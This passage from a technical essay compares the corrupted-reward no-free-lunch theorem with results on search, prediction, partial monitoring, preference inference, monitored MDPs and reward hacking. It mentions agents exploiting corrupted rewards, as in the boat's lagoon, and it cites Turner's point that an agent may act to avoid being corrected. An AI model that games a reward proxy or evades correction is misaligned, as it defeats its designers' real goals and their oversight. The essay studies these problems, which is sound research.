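One can object that this result is obvious, because an agent cannot learn from a signal unconnected with the true reward. The calculation with n states strengthens the objection, since the best worst-case policy there ignores the signal.

Everitt and colleagues concede the point but reply that the result encourages researchers to state precisely how the observed reward relates to the true reward, and then to find out what an agent can do under that relation.

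Stating the assumed relation between observed and true reward is harder than it sounds, but writing it down can reveal that the assumption is a bad one. For example, Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than some small ε, because all their motivating examples violate it. Under that assumption, an agent that maximises observed reward would lose at most 2ε per step, ε from overrating its own choice and ε from underrating the best one. But in the boat's lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0, so ε would have to be so large that the bound is useless.

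The relation also matters because small changes to it can make a large difference. In *partial monitoring*, a branch of learning theory, a learner chooses actions and never sees its losses, only some other feedback. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, describe a game they call hopeless. The learner guesses which of two outcomes an adversary has chosen, loses 1 if it is wrong, and receives the same feedback whatever happens. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, as in the top and bottom rows of the two-room table.

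The spam-filter version adds one action to the hopeless game. The learner still labels each email as spam or not spam without hearing whether it was right, but it can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals the correct label. If c is more than ½, this answer incurs a greater loss than a coin toss would on average, yet having it available reduces the growth of the regret from T to T^(2/3). If c is positive but no more than ½, the regret grows roughly as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 460 or 100 respectively, against 5,000 for tossing a coin in the hopeless game.

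Lattimore and Szepesvári complete a classification that puts every finite game of this kind into one of four groups, with regret that is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. Apart from games where a single action is always best, the hopeless games, whose regret grows as T, are those where the feedback does not let the learner estimate the difference in loss between actions that compete to be the best one. The learner does not need to estimate the loss of any single action. Similarly, an agent that knew which of the two rooms was better could act optimally without knowing either true reward.

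The objection is right that the theorem is easy, but the conclusion that "the signal carries no information" is about a particular class, which has to be specified before anyone can draw that conclusion. A designer who says only that the reward is "mostly right" has not yet excluded anything from the class.

### Typical problems and smaller classes

A single bad member is enough to make the worst-case regret of a class high, so the theorem gives no information about how often agents fail in practice. Finding that out requires looking at actual training runs.

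In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to write code using an automatic checker with deliberately added errors. At error rates of up to 20 percent, an 8-billion-parameter model's average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of its level with a clean checker, and at 30 percent it stayed within about 2 points. The confidence intervals include larger losses, and the researchers warn that the error rate alone does not describe the learning signal.

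*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier results of this sort. One study reported large gains on a mathematics benchmark from training on answers that were supposedly all wrong, but some of them were correct. Another study flipped up to 40 percent of the rewards at random, whereas real checkers usually apply fixed rules and so make the same mistake every time. The second criticism matters most here because a corruption function describes mistakes that recur every time. Robustness to random noise is therefore only weak evidence of robustness to corruption. Nor does the theorem show that training with a flawed checker is bound to fail.

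The theorem does not settle whether any particular smaller class is learnable, so each class needs its own argument. The number of wrong readings is a poor guide to learnability. Suppose the agent knows that every sensor reports 1 − r instead of r. Every reading other than ½ is then wrong, but the agent can learn to act optimally by seeking out low readings. In the haystack environments, at most one reading is wrong, yet the minimax regret is 1 − 1/n.

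Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent learns about the true reward only through the corrupted signal, but designers can often watch the agent and step in. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a similar theorem that measures regret as a proportion of the gap between the best and worst policies for the same reward function. If the agent cannot learn the true reward function, and the possibilities include some function and its reversal, every policy loses at least half of that gap in the worst case. Turner then lets a supervisor replace the agent's policy with the optimal one after t steps. If the agent has stayed in states from which it can return to its starting point within k steps, it loses at most a proportion 1 − γ^(t+k) of the gap, where each step of delay again multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When t and k are both 10, this limit is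 18 percent for γ = 0.99 and 2 percent for γ = 0.999.

Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic, because an agent may act to avoid being corrected. The bound also fails if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before the supervisor arrives.

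## Comparison with no-free-lunch theorems for search and prediction

The two older no-free-lunch theorems, one about search and the other about prediction from examples, date from the 1990s. Everitt and colleagues present their theorem as similar to the one about search. All three show that no method works well without assumptions about the problem. In search and prediction, the learner could get the information it lacks by looking at more points, but an agent with a corrupted reward cannot.

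### Three points and eight functions

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function f, which assigns a value from a finite set Y to each point of a finite set X. At each step, the algorithm uses the results so far to pick a point it has not yet tried, then evaluates f there. Its performance after m steps can be any quantity computed from the m values found, such as the highest.

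The theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any sequence d of m values,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all functions f from X to Y, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a sees the sequence d on f. Averaged over all functions, every algorithm therefore performs equally well. An algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner than one that heads for lower values, and neither does better than picking untried points at random.

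In a small example, two search algorithms explore three points, each with the value 0 or 1. The first always tries points 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The second starts at point 1, then tries point 2 before point 3 if the value there is 1, and point 3 before point 2 if it is 0.

| Values of f at points 1, 2, 3 | Fixed searcher sees | Adaptive searcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
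| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

Each of the eight possible sequences occurs exactly once for each searcher. The searchers differ only on the second and third functions, where one finds the 1 at its second step and the other at its third. Over the seven functions that contain a 1, both take an average of 11/7 (about 1.57) steps to find one.

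This happens because the values a searcher has seen do not constrain the others. Of the functions that fit those values, half have a 0 at any given untried point and half have a 1, so the next value is equally likely to be either one wherever the searcher looks.

The rule against repeating points matters because a searcher that looked at point 1 three times would find a 1 in only four of the eight functions, while the two searchers in the table find a 1 in seven. Wolpert and Macready knew that many practical algorithms revisit points, and compared algorithms by the number of distinct points they try. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting points breaks the theorem's conditions.

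### Which sets of functions produce a tie

Algorithms can tie even when their performance is averaged over only some functions. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling the points of any function in the set gives a function in the set. In the sharpened version of the theorem, all non-repeating algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

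The three functions with a single 1, namely 001, 010 and 100, form such a set. Every searcher, including both in the table, needs two steps on average to find the 1. If we remove 100, the set is no longer closed, and the searchers' averages can differ. A searcher that tries point 2 and then point 3 needs 1.5 steps on average, while one that starts at point 1 wastes a step and needs 2.5.

Few sets are closed in this way. With three points and two values, 0 and 1, there are 256 sets of functions, counting the empty one. A closed set must contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so only 2⁴ = 16 sets are closed. With ten points, 2¹¹ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that the closed share is negligible in general, and argued that practical problems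 are unlikely to form a closed set. For example, neighbouring points on a map of altitudes tend to have similar values, and shuffling the points destroys this pattern.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the same two researchers extended the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All algorithms then tie if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different order have the same probability. So 001 and 100 must be equally likely, but 001 and 011 need not be.

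### Predicting unseen labels

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives inputs with their correct labels and must predict the labels of other inputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that algorithms tie in a similar way on this problem. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on the same number of possible labellings. The result counts only errors on inputs outside the training data, since an algorithm could get the others right by memorising their labels.

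*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem for prediction with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. If someone has tasted six kinds, there are four possible ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one labelling, one kind in two labellings, and neither in the last. Every method of prediction therefore has an average error of one half across the four labellings.

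Wolpert's best-known example compares cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, with "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation tests each method on held-out data and picks the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. By the theorem, the two perform equally well on average over all possible labellings.

The tie holds if every wrong label counts as an error of 1 and every right one as 0, but Wolpert notes that it fails for other losses, such as the squared difference between prediction and label. If a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, predicting either value gives an expected squared error of ½, while predicting 0.5 always gives ¼. Caution therefore lowers even the average error, whereas with corrupted rewards it only improves the worst case.

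### How the three theorems differ

| | Search | Prediction | Corrupted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The value at each point | The label of each input | The true reward of each state, and how the sensor distorts it |
| What the learner sees | The correct value at each point it tries | The correct labels of the training inputs | The observed reward, which may be wrong in any state |
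| Kind of result | Average over all functions | Average over all labellings | Worst case over the class |
| Symmetry behind it | Permuting the points | Changing the labels of unseen inputs | Reversing the true rewards while the observed rewards stay the same |
| What is still unknown after trying everything | Nothing | Nothing | Which states are good |

The last row shows the most important difference. After three steps, both searchers in the three-point example know the whole function, and the theorem concerns only how quickly they find a good value before then. In a CRMDP, even a visited state is like an unseen input, because the agent never receives its label.

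The search theorem therefore does not stop an agent that can return to good states from doing well. Suppose an agent can move between any two of 100 states in one step, and its reward readings are correct. It can visit every state once and then stay in the best one. Whatever the reward function is, the agent loses at most 100 points in total, or 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps. Under arbitrary corruption, the minimax regret is 0.99 per step. Wolpert and Macready also score a search by the values the algorithm has seen. An agent likewise scored on its observed rewards would face an ordinary MDP and could learn to do well.

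Average-case and worst-case results are more similar than they look, because corrupted rewards also produce a tie on average if an environment and its mirror are always equally likely. But neither kind of result implies the other. Wolpert and Macready say that their theorems do not directly address worst cases, and that one algorithm may do much better than another on some function without ever doing much worse on any other. In the two-room example, splitting time evenly ties on average with always choosing A but has half the worst-case regret.

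Prediction also has a worst-case no-free-lunch theorem, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite from a textbook. For every algorithm that trains on at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is above one quarter but another algorithm makes no errors. This theorem is closer in form to the corrupt reward theorem than Wolpert's result is, since it requires no probability distribution over tasks. However, it still depends on a shortage of data, which ends once the algorithm has seen every input.

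The effect of a symmetry depends on whether the learner can see the change. Moving the single 1 from point 2 to point 3 changes what a searcher sees at point 2, but reversing the true rewards in a CRMDP, with the matching change in the corruption, leaves every reading the same. A permutation can be just as damaging if it doesn't change the readings, as in the haystack environments, where every reading was 0. With correct readings, the same set of true reward functions is easy to learn, even though it is closed under permutation.

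Reversal does not make all search algorithms perform equally. The functions 110 and 001 are reversals of each other, with the 0s and 1s swapped. The value at point 1 identifies the function, so an algorithm can start there and go straight to point 3 if the value is 0. It finds a 1 in 1.5 steps on average over the two functions, while an algorithm that tries the points in order needs 2.

### Escaping the search theorem with a simplicity prior

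Suppose P(f) is the probability that f is the function to be searched. Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's chance of obtaining a given result is

Σ P(f) × (probability that the algorithm obtains that result on f).

The world determines the first factor and the algorithm determines the second. An algorithm does well if it tends to succeed on the functions that are likely to come up, which Wolpert and Macready describe as being "aligned" with the distribution. If P(f) is the same for every function, no algorithm is better aligned than another, so outperforming other algorithms requires an uneven P(f) and an algorithm that suits it.

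Any specialist can supply an uneven distribution for a narrow field. A simplicity prior is more ambitious, since it is meant to cover all fields at once. Its standard form is the universal distribution, which gives each function a probability proportional to

2^(−K(f)),

where K(f), the function's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints all its values. A function that needs 10 bits more than another is about a thousand times less likely. Up to a constant factor, the same distribution results from feeding coin tosses to a computer as a program and seeing what it prints. It is therefore a natural choice for someone who believes that a computer program of some sort generated the function.

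Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that algorithms don't all perform equally well under the universal distribution if there are enough points. Take two functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program of fixed length can print the function. If it is at an arbitrary point among a million, the program may need about 20 bits just to specify where. The two functions take each value equally often, so they would have to be equally likely for all algorithms to perform equally well, but the universal distribution gives the first a higher probability because its program is shorter. Some algorithms also do better than others on the measure that matters most in practice, the number of points an algorithm has to try before it finds the maximum.

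The free lunch is small, though. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any algorithm, the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of points, |X|. For a computable algorithm, their proof uses a short program that takes the algorithm's description, simulates it on every function, and prints the one on which it finds the maximum last. That function is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the algorithm, so its probability does not shrink as |X| grows. Since the algorithm needs |X| tries on it, the expected number of tries is at least c|X| for some constant c.

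A second proof covers every algorithm, including those that no computer could run. Functions with a single 1 are all fairly simple, because a program only needs to specify the position of the 1, which takes about log₂|X| bits. Together these functions have at least a fixed share of the probability, regardless of the number of points. Every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average on them, so the overall average also grows in proportion to |X|.

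The constants may be tiny. For an algorithm whose description takes 100 bits, c is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so c|X| is less than one try until there are around 2¹⁰⁰ points. The result therefore allows large differences between algorithms on problems of realistic size, but it rules out a search time that grows more slowly than the number of points. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter conclude that simplicity alone does not determine how hard a function is to search. Simplicity works better in prediction, where methods based on the universal distribution are optimal in a certain sense.

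### The dispute over uniform averages

Critics of these theorems say that a uniform average over all functions has little to do with real problems. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, assuming that all labellings are equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because each unseen label is then equally likely to take either value, however many others one has seen. All algorithms therefore perform equally well on average under this assumption.

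Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, back this criticism with measurements. The chance that a uniformly random string of bits can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so almost no random data can be compressed much. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including standard collections of small photographs, and achieved so much compression that the labels were almost certainly not uniformly random. Networks designed for images also generalised when trained on tables of data on subjects such as airline delays. Even untrained language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a similar bias towards simplicity in networks that compute functions of 0s and 1s. The bias vanishes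 in a limit that the paper calls fully chaotic, where all functions become equally likely.

Wolpert replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the uniform average is a way of counting the problems on which one algorithm beats another, and was never meant to describe the world. Algorithms also tie when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over functions, so the fact that the real distribution is uneven does not favour any particular algorithm. Wolpert and Macready had made the same point in 1997, writing that structure in a problem justifies an algorithm only if one knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. On this view, a simplicity prior is consistent with the theorems because it is an additional assumption.

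Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this unconvincing because averaging evenly over distributions raises the original worry again, now about the distribution over distributions. They see no reason why the user of an algorithm should have to refute a uniform distribution that Wolpert has not justified. They do accept the weaker conclusion that every algorithm working from data alone fails somewhere that another algorithm would succeed. But they add that many standard methods also use a model that the user supplies to suit the problem, and that such a method can be judged by how well it does given that model.

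The weaker conclusion seems to be the right one to draw about corrupted rewards. The worst-case theorem does not average over anything, so the objection to uniform averages does not apply to it. A critic would instead have to identify environments in the class that could not occur. Wolpert's point also holds, since an agent gains nothing from a regularity in its sensor's errors that neither it nor its designers know about.

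*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that past experience cannot be the only source of such knowledge. If each past problem counts as one data point and the next problem as an unseen one, the theorem for prediction applies again, and past problems give no information about the next. The paper illustrates this with creatures that are each born with a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs and survive each day's test only if their output equals the input. If the initial population contains every function equally often, the survivors of three tests on different inputs have a 1 in 19 chance of passing a fourth on a new input. Evolution can improve these odds only if some functions were more common than others from the start.

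Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a bias towards programs that are short given all the information one already has. They prove that another prediction method can beat this one only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. They also acknowledge the old problem that simplicity depends on the language of description. Any prior counts as a simplicity prior in a language that gives short names to whatever the prior favours.

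Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are more sceptical. Classical theorems show that if an algorithm chooses from a small enough class of models, its error on the training data is a good guide to its error on new data. Recent explanations of neural networks rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training produces, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this simplicity to good predictions.

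Goldblum and colleagues do use a bound that involves the complexity of a single model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the error on n training examples by at most

√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is roughly the model's description length in bits. For a model of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 6 percentage points. But a bound of the same form holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data, with K ln 2 replaced by the logarithm of one over the model's prior probability. The mathematics therefore gives simplicity no special status. The case for it rests on the observation that simple models do fit real data, which is good evidence but not a proof.

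Such bounds also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. For an agent in a CRMDP, that source is the reward sensor. A preference for simplicity could help the agent predict what the sensor will show in a state it has not visited, but the correct prediction is the same in an environment and in its mirror.

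## Comparison with other impossibility results about unknown rewards

In a CRMDP, the learner never sees the quantity that determines its score. Other problems share this feature, and the most similar is inferring what a person wants from what they do.

### Inferring what a person wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer a person's reward function from their actions. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what the program can infer if it does not know how rational the person is.

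They describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside any shortage of data, they assume the program already knows the person's whole policy and so can predict every action.

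Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and choose what she prefers, or prefer coffee and always choose what she likes less. She may also drink tea out of habit, whatever she prefers. This last possibility makes every reward function compatible with her behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy.

A program that has to choose Ann's drinks faces much the same problem as an agent in a CRMDP. Ann's policy corresponds to the observed reward, and her planner to the corruption function. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore apply the theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the program does, it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under some reward function compatible with Ann's behaviour.

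The correspondence isn't exact, because a sensor reading depends on the true reward of one state, while a person's action can depend on the rewards of all states. Planners can therefore distort the reward in more ways than corruption functions can, so the program's task is no easier.

### A simplicity prior cannot tell a reward from its reverse

An Ann who unfailingly picks the drink she likes less sounds far-fetched, and one might expect a simplicity prior, which gives some search algorithms a small advantage, to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They define the negative of a planner by

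(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) is compatible with Ann's behaviour whenever (p, R) is. Adding two minus signs to a program that prints one pair makes it print the other. If this takes at most c extra bits in a given programming language, the shortest descriptions of the two pairs in that language differ in length by at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in a language contrived to give the right pair a short description.

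They also argue that simplicity favours wrong answers. A planner that always returns Ann's policy, together with a reward of 0 for everything, is compatible with her behaviour. So is a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A short program can build either pair from her policy. Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out her policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than these two.

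A sensible account of Ann would probably take longer to write down, because it would have to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it, since nobody has formally defined such an account. They conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which it cannot get from observation alone.

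### The same argument for corrupted rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann do not apply the argument to corrupted rewards, but the derivation is short. A simplicity prior gives each environment μ a weight w(μ) proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), as it does for functions in the search problem. Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the environment's transitions, true rewards and corruption function.

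To print the mirror environment μ⁻, run the program for μ, replace each R(s) with 1 − R(s), and replace each C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x). The extra instructions take some fixed number of bits, c, however many states there are, so K(μ⁻) ≤ K(μ) + c. Mirroring twice gives back μ, so K(μ) ≤ K(μ⁻) + c as well. Therefore

2^(−c) ≤ w(μ) / w(μ⁻) ≤ 2^c.

If c is 10 bits, for example, the prior favours one environment over the other by at most 1,024 to 1. The agent's observations are always equally likely in both environments, so updating by Bayes' rule never changes these odds. In ordinary prediction, ten observations that are each twice as likely under the less favoured hypothesis would make odds of 1,024 to 1 even.

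The prior will usually favour the uncorrupted environment, because C_s(x) = x is a shorter rule than C_s(x) = 1 − x. More generally, any explanation of a table of readings must contain enough information to compute the table. The explanation that the sensors are right adds almost nothing to that information, so its length is always within a fixed number of bits of the simplest explanation's.

An agent that maximises expected true reward under this prior will therefore mostly trust the signal. In the two-room example, the middle rows do not affect its choice, because both rooms are equally good in them. It settles in A if it considers the top row even slightly more probable than the bottom one. If the bottom row is the true one, its regret is about 1 per step, twice the minimax regret.

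The same problem arises with more states. Once the agent has settled in a favourite state, the full class contains an environment with the same observed rewards in which that state has true reward 0 and every other state has true reward 1. The agent again loses 1 per step, as much as the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for almost every prior, there is some environment in which a Bayesian agent has a single favourite state after visiting all of them.

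A hypothesis can be dangerous without being a complete reversal. One example is "the sensors are right except in the state with the highest reading, where the true reward is 0", which roughly describes the boat's lagoon and the robot's shower. A program can find that state from the readings, so this hypothesis too is only a fixed number of bits longer than "the sensors are right", however many states there are.

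Suppose an agent considers only these two hypotheses, and the lagoon's reading is 1. If the exception takes 10 extra bits, the agent prefers another state to the lagoon only if that state's reading is above about 0.999. If the exception takes one extra bit, a reading above two thirds is enough. The number of extra bits, and therefore the agent's caution, depends on the choice of programming language, which no reward reading can correct.

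A prior that favors working sensors has some merit, because most sensors do work, and an agent that trusts them will do well on average if the prior roughly matches the world. The corresponding assumption about people, that their actions exactly match what they want, is much less plausible. But a designer who relies on the prior is still assuming that the sensor works, and the agent's experience cannot confirm that assumption.

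### Hopeless games

In partial monitoring, a learner chooses actions without ever seeing its losses. Two tables define the game, one giving the loss for each action and outcome and the other giving the feedback. The learner knows both tables but not the outcome. The two-room example takes this form if the action is the choice of room, the loss is 1 minus the true reward, and the feedback is the observed reward.

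| True rewards in A and B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in A minus loss in B | Feedback in A | Feedback in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lattimore and Szepesvári give an exact test for whether the feedback lets the learner estimate the difference in loss between two actions. The learner must be able to assign a number v(action, feedback) to each action and each feedback it might produce, so that the numbers for all the actions add up to the difference in loss in every row. In the two rooms, the sum is v(A, 1) + v(B, 0) in every row, but it would have to equal −1 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so no such numbers exist. Since each room is the better one in some row, the game is hopeless, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Adding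 the other 48 members of the full class would not help, because each new row only adds another equation that the numbers must satisfy.

Feedback can be informative even in a hopeless game. An agent facing all 64 members narrows them to 16 with two readings, but the game is still hopeless because some of those 16 require different rooms.

In Lattimore and Szepesvári's version, an adversary may change the outcome in every round, whereas the true rewards in a CRMDP stay fixed. This difference does not explain the result, because *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) finds the same four groups among games in which the hidden quantity is fixed.

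They also show that regret depends on which possibilities the learner has to consider. In their example, the learner receives the same signal whatever it does. If the hidden quantity is a probability distribution over outcomes, the first action is always better and the regret is zero. If the hidden quantity can also take negative values, the second action may be better, and any learner has linear regret in one of the two cases. In the two-room example, deleting the bottom row reduces the regret to zero because room A is optimal in every remaining row, although the agent still can't tell the rows apart.

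Another response is to change the definition of regret. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, credit Rustichini (1999) with a modified regret that allows guarantees even in hopeless games. This version compares the learner with the best result anyone could guarantee with the same feedback. If only the top and bottom rows are possible, nobody can guarantee more than 0.5 per step, so an agent that splits its time evenly has no regret. If all four rows are possible, both rooms may be worthless, so the best guarantee falls to 0 and no policy has any regret. The modified regret is useful for judging an agent fairly, but it doesn't reduce the true reward a designer would lose.

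### Rewards that the agent never sees

Partial monitoring has no states, so an action affects only the current round. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to agents that move between states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a robot that waters house plants and gets its rewards from the owners. When the owners go out, the robot's task stays the same, but nobody reports the rewards.

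A monitored MDP consists of an ordinary MDP and a monitor, which has states and actions of its own. At each step the monitor either shows the agent the true reward or shows a blank. The agent's score counts the true reward in both cases. If some rewards are always blank, the agent cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only in those rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use these definitions:

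- A monitored MDP is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart.
- It is unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is hopeless, an extreme case of unsolvable, if every policy is optimal for at least one of them.

The same definitions apply to the two-room table. The problem is unsolvable because no policy is optimal in both the top and bottom rows. It is also hopeless, because every policy is optimal in the middle rows. If only the top and bottom rows were possible, the problem would still be unsolvable but not hopeless, since an even split between the rooms is optimal in neither row. The minimax regret is 0.5 per step in both versions, so "hopeless" means something different here than in partial monitoring, and it does not measure how much the agent can lose.

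Solvability extends the test for pairs of environments to whole groups. In the earlier example with three stuck sensors and two good rooms, every pair of environments passes the test, but the group as a whole is unsolvable.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cautious policy for unsolvable problems. The agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, and acts optimally under that assumption. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between three directions. One leads to gold bars and one to a snake. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The cautious agent takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

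A learning agent that assumes the worst about everything it has not yet seen may never try the actions that would reveal a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between two procedures. One collects reward and is pessimistic about rewards that have never appeared, while the other explores to make them appear. They prove that the number of steps the agent needs to come close to the cautious policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

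This policy maximises the reward that the agent can be sure of, rather than minimising worst-case regret. For example, the house robot may know that the kitchen is worth 0.6 but see a blank in the shower instead of a stuck reading of 1. The cautious robot stays in the kitchen and always collects 0.6 per step, but its regret is 0.4 per step if the shower is worth 1. Spending 40 percent of its time in the shower would limit the regret to 0.24 per step, but it would collect only 0.36 per step if the shower is worth 0. In the two rooms, where both rewards are uncertain, the cautious agent assumes that both are 0 and has no reason to prefer either.

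The cautious policy also requires the agent to know which rewards are missing. Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or a blank, to rule out what they call "pathological cases" such as a monitor that always returns 0. CRMDPs model such cases. A sensor stuck at 1 does not produce a blank, and an agent that cannot tell it from a working sensor cannot decide where to be cautious. Under arbitrary corruption any reading might be wrong, so an agent that assumed the worst about every doubtful reading would have to assume the worst everywhere.

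An agent can sometimes do well in a formally unsolvable problem. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network to predict missing rewards from observed ones, and the resulting policies were close to optimal in some unsolvable environments. This works when unobserved states resemble observed ones, which is an extra assumption about the true reward. When the resemblance is misleading, the network predicts wrong rewards and the agent behaves badly. To limit the damage, Mohammedalamen and Bowling have the agent draw N candidate reward models and improve its policy against the average of the k models under which it does worst. A smaller k/N makes the agent more cautious.

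### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers often know that the reward they have written down is only a stand-in, or proxy, for what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise such a proxy. They note that the observed and true rewards of a CRMDP correspond exactly to a proxy and a true reward. In their definition, two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if there are two policies π and π′ in the set with

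J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If there is no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable, and an improvement in one can never make the other worse.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives reward only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values all rooms equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although together they are worth only 2.5.

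Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies contains all small variations of some randomised policy. An unhackable proxy must then rank all the policies in the same way as the true reward function, unless one of the two functions is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

The Alignment Forum post *Defining and characterising reward hacking* outlines a short argument for the case where policies can also depend on the past. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best for both and some policy is worst for both. An agent can toss a biased coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π has the same value as this mixture for some λ = α under the first reward function and for some λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, a mixture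 with λ between them is better than π under one reward function and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. So α = β for every policy, and the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

An example with three rooms shows how strict this is. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and their observed rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, so both rank the rooms in the same order. Staying in the second room earns the same true reward as a mixture of the best and worst rooms with weight α = 0.5 on the best, and the same observed reward as a mixture with weight β = 0.9. The mixture with weight λ = 0.7 earns 0.7 on both. Switching from this mixture to the second room raises the observed reward to 0.9 but lowers the true reward to 0.5, so the pair is hackable. Yet an agent that fully maximises the observed reward ends up in the first room, which is optimal.

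The result is more positive for finite sets of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, points out that the original theorem omitted a condition it needs. The corrected theorem describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. If these counts do not all lie on one line for a finite set of policies, then for every reward function there is a second, non-trivial one that is unhackable with it but does not rank the policies identically.

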